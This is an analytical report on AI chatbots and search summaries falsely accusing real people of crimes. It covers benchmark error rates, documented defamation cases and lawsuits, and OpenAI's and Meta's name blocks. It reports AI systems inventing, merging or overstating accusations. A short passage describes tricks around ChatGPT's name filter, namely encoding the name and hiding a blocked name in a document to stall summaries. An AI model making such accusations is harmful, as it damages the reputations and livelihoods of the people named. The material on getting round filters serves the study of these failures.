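Newer models do considerably better on general tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a roughly 60% lower factual error rate than the model it replaced in ChatGPT on three sets of difficult prompts, one of which consisted of medical, legal and financial questions. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported substantially fewer errors again on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and Astra was much less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. OpenAI chose these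 prompts because they were hard, so the results do not show how often ordinary users receive false answers. Neither card's section on hallucination gives a separate score for questions about people.

Hallucination rates can be hard to compare because the term has more than one definition. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, excludes correct answers and divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and refusals. By that definition, o3's rate on PersonQA rises from 33% to about 80%, and o1's rises from 16% to about 30%.

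The same firm's general-knowledge test also gives each model an index, which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting with 67% accuracy and an index of 43. That implies it answered about 24% of the questions wrong and declined 9%, for a hallucination rate of about 73%. The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not get right. For someone worried about being falsely accused, the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer matters most.

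### Wrong answers and damaging ones

Even an exact error rate for questions about people would not show how often a model makes accusations. There is no reason for a test like PersonQA to penalise an invented conviction more than the wrong university. If a model gets 30% of such questions wrong and one wrong answer in 300 is an accusation, then one answer in 1,000 is damaging. The tests above estimate the error rate but not the share of errors that are accusations, which probably varies greatly with the question.

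*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open language model, comes closer to testing for damaging statements. In a check called "Private Person Defamation", the testers used a two-stage prompt to see whether the model would make up details of a nonexistent lawsuit. They also checked whether it would write a biography that clearly identified a private person but got the facts of their life wrong.

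The model nearly always rejected the fictitious lawsuit, except in the one tested language with relatively little text available for training. It refused most of the biography requests, and when it did answer, it usually added a disclaimer or left the person hard to identify. Results varied widely between languages and between names. The developers published no percentages for this check, and they approved the release partly because other widely used open models did worse.

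This is encouraging evidence that training can suppress invented accusations, but it covers only two of the ways a model can go wrong. Asking about a private person with no public record is a poor way to detect role reversal or overstatement.

### Fame, language and the ethnicity of names

There is little evidence about who these errors harm most. Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom err on frequently repeated facts, such as Einstein's birthday. But fame may protect people less when the question is open-ended. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) reports that when writing biographies of very popular people, larger versions of Pythia, an old family of research models, stated more facts than smaller ones, and a larger share of those facts were false. Pythia is far weaker than current chatbots, so this result doesn't show how accurate they are today, but it is a reason to test long biographies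 separately.

Apertus did worse in its low-resource language, which suggests that someone whose neighbours use such a language may be at greater risk. In *HalluScore*, three models gave false answers to more than 80% of the Arabic questions, but the questions were designed to provoke errors and were not specifically about people.

None of these tests compares names by ethnicity, but there are plausible reasons to expect a difference. Where many people share a few surnames, a model has more people with the same name to confuse. When a name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet, facts about the person may be split among them, making the person seem more obscure under each spelling. The response to "Michael Joordan" shows that a single letter can matter, although there it made the model more cautious. A study comparing ethnic groups would need to match names by how many people have them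 and how much text there is about those people.

### The people most exposed

Under this mechanism, the risk per question should be highest for moderately famous people. Models often refuse to answer questions about complete unknowns, and the training text repeats the main facts about celebrities thousands of times.

Within that middle group, a model's error is most likely to be an accusation, rather than something harmless, when the person's name already appears in text about wrongdoing. Besides whistleblowers, judges and crime reporters, such people include witnesses, victims, lawyers and anyone with a minor offence or a settled lawsuit in their past. People who share a name with a notorious criminal are also at risk, even if almost nothing has been written about them. Leading questions put nearly everyone at risk.

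Researchers could test this prediction by choosing several hundred people at different levels of fame, asking a model neutral questions about each, and counting refusals, harmless errors and accusations separately. If accusations were most common against complete unknowns, the account based on familiar names would be wrong or at least incomplete.

### What retrieval changes

Retrieval should reduce invention and guesses based on a person's field by supplying the missing facts. It helps less with the other three routes, because a search can return a namesake's page and a model can misread an article it has just fetched.

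Two lawsuits allege this kind of misreading in AI summaries. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over summaries that said a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* explains that the US securities regulator had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register a securities offering. The court left the fraud claims undecided, and he later settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The summaries seem to have reported the regulator's accusation correctly but misstated the court's ruling.

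Retrieval therefore probably shifts the risk from people with too little written about them to people whose records are easy to misread. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how large the shift is. The risk could depend heavily on which pages a search returns, because an arrest often gets more coverage than the acquittal that follows it.

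## Who appears in the documented cases of confabulation

Court papers, complaints and news reports describe eleven cases of false accusation by AI systems in enough detail to compare. All look like confabulation, because nobody is known to have asked for a falsehood. The table sorts them by how the system got from a name to an accusation: merging people who share a name, reversing roles, associating someone with a topic, overstating a real record or inventing an accusation outright.

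| Victim | False claim | Product | Public standing | Route | How it came to light | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Went to prison for bribery | ChatGPT | Mayor in rural Australia | Role reversal | Members of the public told him | Threatened to sue in 2023, then dropped it |
| Jonathan Turley | Sexually harassed students | ChatGPT | US law professor and columnist | Invention | Another professor's research query | No lawsuit |
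| Mark Walters | Faced a lawsuit for embezzlement | ChatGPT | US radio host and gun-rights advocate | Invention | A journalist's research query | Lost in May 2025 |
| Jeffery Battle | Went to prison for seditious conspiracy | Bing | US aerospace lecturer and author | Namesake | He learned of it while promoting a book | In arbitration since October 2024 |
| Martin Bernklau | Abused children and swindled widows | Copilot | German court reporter | Topic association | He looked himself up | Prosecutors declined to act |
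| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Murdered two of his sons | ChatGPT | Private person in Norway | Invention | He looked himself up | Privacy complaint filed in March 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric | Faced a state lawsuit over deceptive sales | Google AI Overviews | Minnesota solar contractor | Role reversal | Customers cancelled contracts | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| Ashley MacIsaac | Committed sexual assault and lured a child online | Google AI Overviews | Well-known Canadian fiddler | Namesake | A host cancelled his concert | Sued in February 2026 |
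| Murray (*Murray v. Alphabet*) | Committed sex crimes | Google AI Overviews | Utah man with his own clients | Invention | Apparently through people who confronted him | Moved to federal court in May 2026 |
| Sergii Grybniak | A court found that he committed fraud | Google's AI and Grok | Cryptocurrency entrepreneur | Overstated record | Not known | Suits against Google and X, pending in June 2026 |
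| Two Munich publishers | Ran scams and subscription traps | Google AI Overviews | Publishers of specialist books and magazines | Namesake | A search for the firm's name plus "scam" | Won an injunction in May 2026; Google appealed |

Some of the coding is a matter of judgement. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) explains that Minnesota's attorney general had sued several solar companies and that Google's AI wrongly added Wolf River to the defendants. This case counts as role reversal here because the AI put the wrong party into a real story. In the Walters case, ChatGPT also started from a real lawsuit, but it made up both the accusation and Walters's part in it. When the journalist asked for the full complaint, ChatGPT produced an entire fake document with the wrong case number, according to Walters's own complaint, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes.

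### Battle: two people in one paragraph

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches at an aeronautical university and runs a business as "the Aerospace Professor". In May 2023, while promoting his autobiography, he learned that Microsoft's Bing was confusing him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted after trying to join the Taliban.

Bing's summary began by correctly listing the professor's company, military service and degrees. The next sentence started with "However" and said that Battle had received eighteen years in prison for seditious conspiracy, which was true of a terrorist with almost the same name. Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition". The summary also linked to the terrorist's Wikipedia page, where a careful reader could have noticed the different spelling and the middle name, but anyone who trusted the link without checking would have taken it as confirmation.

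Battle sued in July 2023, and in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, which is usually private. Quinn Emanuel warn that the case may therefore never produce a published ruling.

In two other cases the names were less alike. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Wrongly Accused a Musician of Being a Sex Offender* quotes a press report that Google's AI seems to have attributed to Ashley MacIsaac the crimes of a man in Atlantic Canada who shares only his surname. AI summaries also confused the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 with a company that had a similar name. LG München I (2026) reproduces the summaries. One described the publisher as "also known as" the other company. Another accused it of trading under different names to avoid being traced, and gave the other company's name as an example.

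### Hood: the whistleblower as culprit

Brian Hood alerted the authorities and the media to the bribery of officials in Indonesia and Malaysia by agents of Securency, a banknote business then owned by Australia's central bank. ChatGPT said he had been involved in paying the bribes and had gone to jail for it.

Most of ChatGPT's answer was right. There had been a scandal involving foreign officials, and Hood had a part in it. Somebody checking the answer against old news reports would have found his name beside the right company and crime, and would have had to read on to learn whether he had committed the crime or reported it.

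Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023, the first step towards a defamation case in Australia. He later dropped the claim because a newer version of ChatGPT correctly described him as the whistleblower and he felt his media campaign had made its point. Browning reports that he also cited the cost of fighting a large technology company and the difficulty of proving how many people had seen the statement. Without the initial publicity, the public would not have learned of a claim like this.

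### Bernklau: the reporter as criminal

Martin Bernklau spent decades covering trials around the German town of Tübingen. In 2024 he typed his name into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, which described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a fraudster who preyed on widows. The crimes resembled ones he had written about. Copilot also gave his address and telephone number.

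A court report is unusually easy to misread in this way because the reporter's name appears at the top, with no verb to show what the reporter did, and everything below it is about a crime. German newspapers also commonly shorten or omit defendants' names, so the byline may be the only full name on the page. Copilot searches the web and may well have had his articles among its sources when it produced the accusation, in which case more retrieval would not have helped him.

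Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint because no person had made the statements. He also went to a data protection authority. The accusations then disappeared but came back within days.

ChatGPT may have named Jonathan Turley partly for a similar reason. Professor Eugene Volokh exposed the case when he asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment at American law schools. Turley was a plausible name to offer because he was a law professor and a great deal had been written about him. ChatGPT invented everything else, including a trip to Alaska and a 2018 *Washington Post* article. It placed him at Georgetown University, where he has never taught.

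### Grybniak: an accusation becomes a verdict

Sergii Grybniak's company raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors by selling crypto tokens. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register the sale. He then settled and agreed to a $100,000 penalty.

According to his lawsuits, Google's AI and X's chatbot Grok both presented the fraud accusation as a court finding. The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces a Grok answer that attributes the finding to the SEC "and a federal court ruling".

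Two companies' systems made much the same mistake, which suggests that the public record is easy to misread. The settlement includes an injunction under parts of a law that lawyers commonly call an antifraud provision. Grybniak says those parts cover negligence and do not require intent to deceive. A hurried human reader could miss that too, and Volokh notes that people often sue newspapers over the same kind of overstatement.

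### Volokh's count of American lawsuits

Eugene Volokh keeps a running count of US lawsuits over allegedly libellous AI output. In June 2026 he listed Grybniak's suits against Google and X as the eighth and ninth. A *New York Times* article from November 2025, which The Star reprinted as *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, had counted at least six.

Volokh doesn't list the nine lawsuits in that post, but seven plaintiffs would account for them. Walters, Battle, Wolf River, Murray and James Keene have each brought one, and Grybniak and Robby Starbuck have each brought two. Starbuck's first was against Meta, which settled in August 2025 without formally responding to the suit and took him on as an adviser.

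The latest published figure in early December 2026 was still nine. Reason's *Large Libel Models* page, which collects Volokh's posts on the subject, has nothing newer than the July ruling that let Starbuck's case against Google go ahead. The page also omits Murray's suit, so it could be missing later suits.

A broader definition would give a higher number. Browning's survey includes a suit by Mecum Auctions against the review site Trustpilot, and Quinn Emanuel describe a class action claiming that sexualised images made by Grok were defamatory. Those two would bring the total to eleven, if the reconstruction above is right.

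These totals are weak evidence of how often AI systems falsely accuse people. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* cites an analysis that found inaccuracies in roughly 10% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Only a small share of those errors can be accusations, but Google answers so many searches that even a small share could be a large number. The number of lawsuits probably depends far more on who finds out and can afford to sue than on how often false accusations occur.

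### Do lawyers, journalists, politicians and activists fare worst?

The cases of Hood, Turley and Walters all made the news in the first half of 2023. Together with those of Bernklau and Starbuck, they could give the impression that AI systems are especially prone to accuse people who work in law, the media or politics.

The table is more mixed, with four of its nine individuals (Hood, Turley, Walters and Bernklau) fitting the description. The others are an aerospace lecturer, a fiddler, an entrepreneur and two people with no known public role. Adding Starbuck, an activist, and Keene, an author and former FBI operative, brings the count to five of eleven.

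That is still far more than such people's share of the population. Suppose lawyers, journalists, politicians and activists make up 2% of adults. If they supply four of nine cases, each of them is about 39 times as likely to appear in the record as anyone else:

(4 ÷ 0.02) ÷ (5 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 39

This result can arise even if the models treat them no differently from anyone else. If they are asked about five times as often, are twice as likely to hear about a false answer, and are four times as likely to get it into court or the news, the combined effect is a factor of 40 (5 × 2 × 4). These numbers are made up, apart from the case counts, but they show how moderate differences at each stage can multiply into a pattern that looks like a fault in the model.

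Only the first of those three factors affects how many people are harmed. The other two, hearing about the answer and publicising it, only make an existing harm visible. A fourth possibility is that models make more accusations per question about people in these occupations. The cases of Hood and Bernklau, whose names appeared alongside other people's crimes because of their work or history, give this some support, but two cases are too few to say how large the effect is.

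### How victims find out

Among the known victims, only Bernklau and Holmen had clearly searched for their own names. Volokh found the accusation against Turley through a query of his own, and a journalist found the one against Walters the same way. Wolf River, Hood and MacIsaac heard about the statements from other people.

MacIsaac learned of the accusations in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that the First Nation later apologised publicly. He might never have known why the concert was cancelled if the organisers had said only that their plans had changed.

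Murray's complaint describes hostile calls and strangers questioning him in shops and petrol stations. People he had hired to clean his home stopped coming after their mother heard the accusations, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*. These are allegations, but they suggest another bias in the documented cases. A victim in a small community may learn of a false claim sooner, because he meets the people who read it.

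The product also affects which cases come to light. ChatGPT's four accusations all date from 2023 or 2024, and someone had to ask the chatbot a question to see them. The Google cases, which began to surface in late 2024, mostly involve summaries that appear above ordinary search results. More people come across those by chance, including customers or neighbours who may tell the victim. Google could therefore dominate the recent cases in the table because false statements are easier to notice there. Its dominance is poor evidence that its models are less accurate than other companies' chatbots.

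Who appears in the documented cases also depends on what people ask. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Model*, Volokh answers readers who thought he had primed a chatbot by asking what various people were accused or convicted of. He replies that people could plausibly ask such questions in search of the truth. That is fair, but the victims he finds this way are people whose possible crimes somebody thought to ask about. Sometimes the software suggests the prompt. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that Google's autocomplete offered the German word for "scam" after the Munich publisher's name, and the AI summary appeared once a user chose that suggestion.

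### Why most cases never surface

A person who discovers a false accusation still has to get someone's attention. Turley could write about his in *USA Today*. MacIsaac said that law firms from across Canada had offered to take his case for free, but that was after the story had reached the press. Someone less well known with the same complaint would probably have to pay for a lawyer.

Holmen's case is the best evidence that obscure people are among the victims. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It mixed these false claims with his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. His case became public because noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Norway's data protection authority. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web and no longer called him a murderer.

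His case also fits poorly with the idea that models are most dangerous to moderately famous people and tend to decline questions about unknown ones. On that view, ChatGPT should have said it didn't know who he was. One failure doesn't refute a claim about averages, but we can't tell from the documented cases whether he was a rare exception or one of thousands.

Less serious accusations are almost entirely missing from the table. Four of the eleven cases involve sexual misconduct, five involve fraud, bribery or other financial wrongdoing, and two involve murder or terrorism. None is a false claim that someone was sacked for lateness or went bankrupt. Models presumably make such errors too, and people could lose jobs because of them, but few would hire a lawyer over them.

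The courts filter cases further. ChatGPT's false statement about Walters reached one journalist, who didn't believe it, and Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages. Inforrm points out that a claimant in a similar case in England would struggle to show serious harm, and that AI answers can vary so much between users that it is hard to establish how many people saw a statement. Lawyers who know this will turn away clients whose only evidence is a screenshot.

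Strong claims can disappear too. Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, told the *Times* that she expects companies to settle when they look vulnerable. If she is right, the remaining court decisions will make AI companies look more successful than they are. Settlements reached before a lawsuit may leave no record.

### What an unbiased sample would need

An unbiased study would have to start with people who had not complained. Researchers could draw names at random from an electoral roll or a business register, then add people from each occupation they wanted to compare. They would record how common each name was and how much had been written about the person.

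Researchers would then need realistic questions. Logs from a chatbot or search company could show how often users ask "Who is she?" and how often they ask "What was she convicted of?" Without logs, researchers could test both kinds of question and report each result, but they wouldn't know which was closer to ordinary use.

Checkers would compare every answer with the public record, ideally without knowing which occupation the researchers were interested in. Some accusations will turn out to be true, and failing to find a conviction doesn't prove there isn't one. The researchers should also keep the answers private, since publishing them would spread the falsehoods they were trying to measure.

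Comparing how often models falsely accuse different groups would take a large sample. If one answer in 1,000 contains a false accusation, a study needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one. If the true rate is one in 1,000 for accountants and two in 1,000 for lawyers, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 23,500 answers per group by the standard formula. Asking about 235 lawyers a hundred times each would not be enough, because a model that confuses one lawyer with a criminal may repeat the error, and the repeats would be wrongly counted as separate observations.

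Such a study could report two rates. The first, averaged over people, is the chance that a model accuses a randomly chosen lawyer. The second weights each person by how often users ask about them, which gives the share of real answers that contain an accusation. Lawyers could have a low first rate and still receive many false accusations because users ask about them so often.

A cheaper option would be to examine the complaints that AI companies receive. These would include many people who never sued or spoke to a reporter, but would miss those who didn't know about the accusation or couldn't find the right form. The Munich publishers had a lawyer, yet when they emailed Google on 2 February 2026, Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form.

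### Why companies can show harm more easily

In late 2024, staff at Wolf River Electric noticed an unusual number of cancellations and asked the customers why. The customers said that, according to Google, the company had settled a lawsuit with the attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but there had been no lawsuit or settlement.

A cancelled contract is valuable evidence because it has a date, a price and a customer who can testify to having read the statement, believed it and acted on it. Wolf River's complaint lists $388,000 in terminated contracts, and several legal experts told the *Times* that the case looked particularly strong partly because of those documented losses. The company is also unlikely to count as a public figure, so it would have to prove only carelessness.

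Even here, most of the claimed harm is much harder to document. Wolf River told Google that it had lost nearly $25 million in sales in 2024, but the terminated contracts account for less than 2% of that. The rest would have to include lost sales to people who read the summary and never called. The company's chief executive says competitors also repeated the false claim to potential customers, who might not have known that it came from an AI.

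The Munich publishers, by contrast, asked the court to stop Google from repeating the statements and did not seek compensation, so they did not need to estimate lost sales. They had saved the summaries from two searches in January 2026 and a similar one from 10 February, after their complaint. The court largely ruled in their favour on 28 May. DLA Piper (2026) reported in June that the case was on appeal.

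Company and individual victims sometimes overlap. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that four of Wolf River's officers are plaintiffs alongside the business because some of Google's summaries also named them. Self-employed people share some of a company's advantages in showing harm. MacIsaac can point to a cancelled concert, and Murray says he lost clients and contracts. MacIsaac is seeking at least $1.5 million, though Search Engine Journal notes that no court has tested his claims.

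Someone with an ordinary job rarely has evidence like this. An employer who reads a false claim that an applicant has a conviction can choose someone else, and a landlord can say the flat has gone. Neither has any reason to explain, so the person may not find out that there is a false claim to correct.

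## The names ChatGPT would not write

People who discover that a chatbot is making false claims about them usually want the company to stop the claims. OpenAI seems to have done this for a handful of people by preventing ChatGPT from writing their names.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) describes how it would start to answer a question about him, then delete what it had written and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing Mayer's, Zittrain's or Turley's name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ended the chat.

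### Evidence of a rule outside the model

A name block is a fixed rule, separate from the language model, that stops a chatbot's answer when a listed name appears. OpenAI has not published its rule, but the way ChatGPT failed is hard to explain without one.

The names caused trouble only in the ChatGPT apps. OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive its reply. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, notes that the API handled the names normally. A fault inside the model should have appeared in both the apps and the API.

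The deleted answers also suggest that the software around the model was responsible. A model declines a question by generating a refusal one token at a time, and only the software can erase words already on the user's screen.

Users also tried disguising the name. When they asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, they got the error. But a reply to Meigo's *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reports that ChatGPT understood the name in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Both results make sense if software was comparing plain text with a list. It would have caught the reversed name when ChatGPT wrote it out correctly, but missed the encoded name as long as ChatGPT did not write it in plain text. The rule therefore seems to have covered answers as well as prompts.

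*Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a rival theory that blames glitch tokens, which appear so rarely in training data that a model reacts to them erratically. But glitch tokens would have caused problems through the API too. OpenAI also fixed Mayer's name within days, which is far easier to do by editing a list than by retraining a model.

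### What is known about each name

| Name | Who he is | Published false claim by ChatGPT | Other possible reason for a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Went to prison for bribery | Threatened to sue |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Sexually harassed students | Complained publicly |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection lawyer | None known | Wrote about having his data deleted |
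| David Mayer | Uncertain, perhaps a theatre historian | None known | Possibly mistaken identity; OpenAI says its tool made an error |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None known | None known |
| David Faber | US television news anchor | None known | None known |

Hood's block is the oldest one known. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that a reader pointed it out in 2023, about a month after Hood threatened to sue. In a comment below the article, the Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards writes that the filter dates from April 2023, after a defamation settlement with Hood, and is meant to stop ChatGPT from making things up about people. Techdirt considers his explanation speculative. Edwards replies that OpenAI reads his articles and has not disputed it, but OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that he is right. Other accounts say Hood dropped his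 claim rather than settling it.

Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him, so a public complaint may have been enough to get his name blocked.

Scorza posted in 2023 about using the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to delete the data ChatGPT had on him. Techdirt infers that OpenAI blocked his name in response. That is plausible, because a company can't remove one person's data from a trained model the way it can delete an entry from a database.

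Zittrain has lectured on the right to be forgotten, but he says he never asked OpenAI to exclude him. One early theory was that the blocks were related to copyright, because the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI cites work by both Zittrain and Turley. 404 Media tested this by entering the names of other writers whose work the lawsuit cites, and none caused an error. Nobody has found a reason for Faber's block, though Techdirt suggests another GDPR request.

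It is unclear which David Mayer the block concerned. One candidate is a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) recounts how the professor had payments frozen and travel plans thwarted because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used his name as an alias. ChatGPT had no part in this serious case of mistaken identity, and nobody has shown that the case led to the block. Others suspected that the block concerned the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who said he had not asked for his name to be removed. ChatGPT did answer questions about "David de Rothschild".

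OpenAI explained only Mayer's case, saying that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". For the other names, it said only that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. After the fix, ChatGPT told the *Times* that it could normally mention any name unless the matter was harmful or private, although it still would not write the other five names.

### Do the blocks show that false claims come back?

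OpenAI, which knew its models better than outsiders did, probably expected ChatGPT to repeat its false claims about Hood and Turley. A company is unlikely to make its main product fail on a mayor's name over an error it expects never to see again.

Turley's case offers some support. He writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that the *Washington Post* found Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, repeating the accusation against him. But Bing also searched the web, so it could have taken the story from coverage of ChatGPT's mistake. In that case, the repetition would not be evidence that the model kept inventing the accusation.

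The decision to block a name reveals very little about how likely the company thought a repeat was. Suppose defending a lawsuit costs $500,000, while blocking a name costs $500 in staff time and annoyed users. The block is then worthwhile if it prevents even a one-in-1,000 chance of a lawsuit:

500 ÷ 500,000 = 0.001

These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever blocking a name costs much less than litigation. OpenAI could have blocked Hood's name after one complaint even if it thought another false claim was very unlikely.

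The six names are also a poor sample of OpenAI's list. Turley suggests that ChatGPT told false stories about all six, but only he and Hood have a published example. Even two out of six may overstate the share of confabulation victims on the list, because anyone looking for more blocked names after "David Mayer" became famous would naturally have tried people who had accused ChatGPT of defaming them. If OpenAI had also blocked hundreds of private people after privacy requests, users guessing at names would have found almost none of them.

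OpenAI also may not have blocked the name of every victim it knew about. Mark Walters was suing the company at the time over ChatGPT's false embezzlement claim, but his name is not among the six.

The API still answered questions about Hood and Turley, so researchers could have tested the inference directly by asking the underlying models about both men many times and counting the false accusations. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

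### Who pays for a block

A rule that matches text applies to everyone named David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, which the chatbot then refused to acknowledge. Someone actually named David Faber who wanted help with an email would have had to remove his signature first.

The block also stopped ChatGPT from saying anything true about the person it was supposed to protect. Someone who had heard that Hood went to prison could not ask ChatGPT and learn that he was the whistleblower. Turley complains that victims can be "seen falsely as a felon or be unseen entirely". The protection was also incomplete, because the false claim could still appear in products built on the API.

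Anyone could also use a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from working on a document. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* warns of "potential adversarial vulnerabilities" without describing an attack. A company could, for example, put "Jonathan Turley" in tiny white letters in a contract that it didn't want customers to examine closely. A customer who pasted the whole contract into ChatGPT and asked for a summary would get an error message instead.

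### Meta's block on Robby Starbuck

Before his dispute with Google, Robby Starbuck had a similar one with Meta. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), says he learned on August 5, 2024, that the company's chatbot, Meta AI, was falsely placing him at the Capitol riot. His lawyer wrote to Meta the same day. Starbuck was campaigning against Harley-Davidson's diversity policies at the time, and he says an unhappy dealership had posted a screenshot of the claim to attack him (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*).

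On August 23 Meta's lawyer said the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about Starbuck and considered the matter closed. Meta released a new version of its model in late September. But in December Meta AI told one of his relatives and one of his colleagues that he had been at the riot, and told the colleague that he had been charged with a misdemeanour.

This is better evidence than OpenAI's blocks that false claims can return, because it describes the same accusation appearing in different people's conversations over several months. But it comes from one side in a lawsuit, and people close to Starbuck may have asked specifically about the riot. It does not show how often an ordinary user would have seen the claim.

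By April 11, 2025, Meta AI's website was answering questions about Starbuck with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." He argues that this made matters worse, because users would wonder what he had done to get his name banned.

The block was also incomplete. Starbuck said that Meta AI still included his name in news stories, so users could see it there and ask for more. That month, he also asked who was credited with changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and its answer to his next prompt mentioned his "involvement in the January 6th Capitol riot".

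The most likely explanation is that Meta's rule looked for his full name in the user's question. Such a rule would miss the name if it came from a retrieved article or the chatbot's own answer, and the user could then ask about "him". OpenAI's rule would probably have stopped the answer as soon as the name appeared.

Meta AI's voice feature was another gap. Around April 21, it repeated the riot claim to one of Starbuck's colleagues and added that Starbuck had pleaded guilty and promoted Holocaust denial. When Starbuck asked the voice feature whether he was fit to be around children, it suggested that authorities consider removing his parental rights. His question was leading, but the feature should not have had a false criminal record to draw on.

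Starbuck sued on April 29, seeking more than $5 million. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, apologised within days and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". Deseret News' *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (2025) reports that by May 2 Meta AI was answering simple questions about Starbuck again. Its answers described his career and the lawsuit, and said that Meta AI had made false claims about him. A user who had seen the accusation could now learn that it was wrong, which the block had prevented.

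In a joint statement announcing their settlement that August, Starbuck and Meta praised Meta's "tremendous strides" on accuracy but did not explain what it had changed (Fox Business, *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*). Starbuck was to advise Meta on hallucinations as well as political bias. Because the case settled, no court examined why the claim kept returning or how the block worked.

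### Removal requests in 2026

It is unclear whether OpenAI still blocks the five remaining names. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that they still caused errors after OpenAI fixed Mayer's, but nobody seems to have published a full check since.

OpenAI now has a formal procedure for people who want ChatGPT to stop giving out information about them. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, which dates from about May 2026, the company asks applicants for proof of identity, links to the chats in question and detailed reasons. It weighs each person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, based on factors including the person's role in public life and the accuracy of the information.

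This procedure could be far more precise than banning a name, since an applicant can object to a single false statement. But OpenAI does not explain how it removes statements, so it could still be using name filters in some cases. The procedure is also difficult for someone who has only heard about an accusation from a neighbour and has no chat to link to. OpenAI says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so applicants have to supply evidence that a claim is wrong.

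Moon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* that ChatGPT has also been refusing to imitate well-known writers, living and dead. This restricts what users can ask ChatGPT to do with an author's work, and is not evidence that the old list of names is still in use.

Anyone can check for a name block by asking a neutral question that includes the name in the ChatGPT app, then asking the same model the same question through the API. If the app repeatedly stops with an error and the API answers normally, the name is probably blocked. This check is worth doing before concluding that a false accusation has gone away, because a block can hide an accusation that the model would still make.

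## Whom people choose when they use AI to attack someone

Blocking Brian Hood's name can stop ChatGPT from falsely accusing him of a crime when a stranger asks who he is. It would do little against someone who wanted to smear him, because that person could use another program or write the smear by hand. People who use AI to attack someone have usually chosen their target before they open any AI tool. Whether a person has enemies is therefore a better guide to their risk than which model those enemies use.

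In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. According to SC Media's *OpenAI*, the user then turned to other language models but kept the same target.

Models affect how many people get attacked and in what way. When the chatbot Grok let users digitally undress almost anyone in a photograph, they made millions of sexualised images in under two weeks.

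The operators in the documented cases fall roughly into three groups: people with a personal grudge, people running a political campaign, and crowds of users who harass strangers and acquaintances.

### A grudge at a Baltimore school

On January 17, 2024, people began sharing an audio clip in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The clip was fake, and according to police and prosecutors, Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had made it with AI software. Education Week (2024) reports that it went viral and divided the school community over whether it was real.

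Police charged Darien that April with offences including theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, according to Newsday. A year later he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour, disturbing school operations. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that the prosecution has enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. A judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

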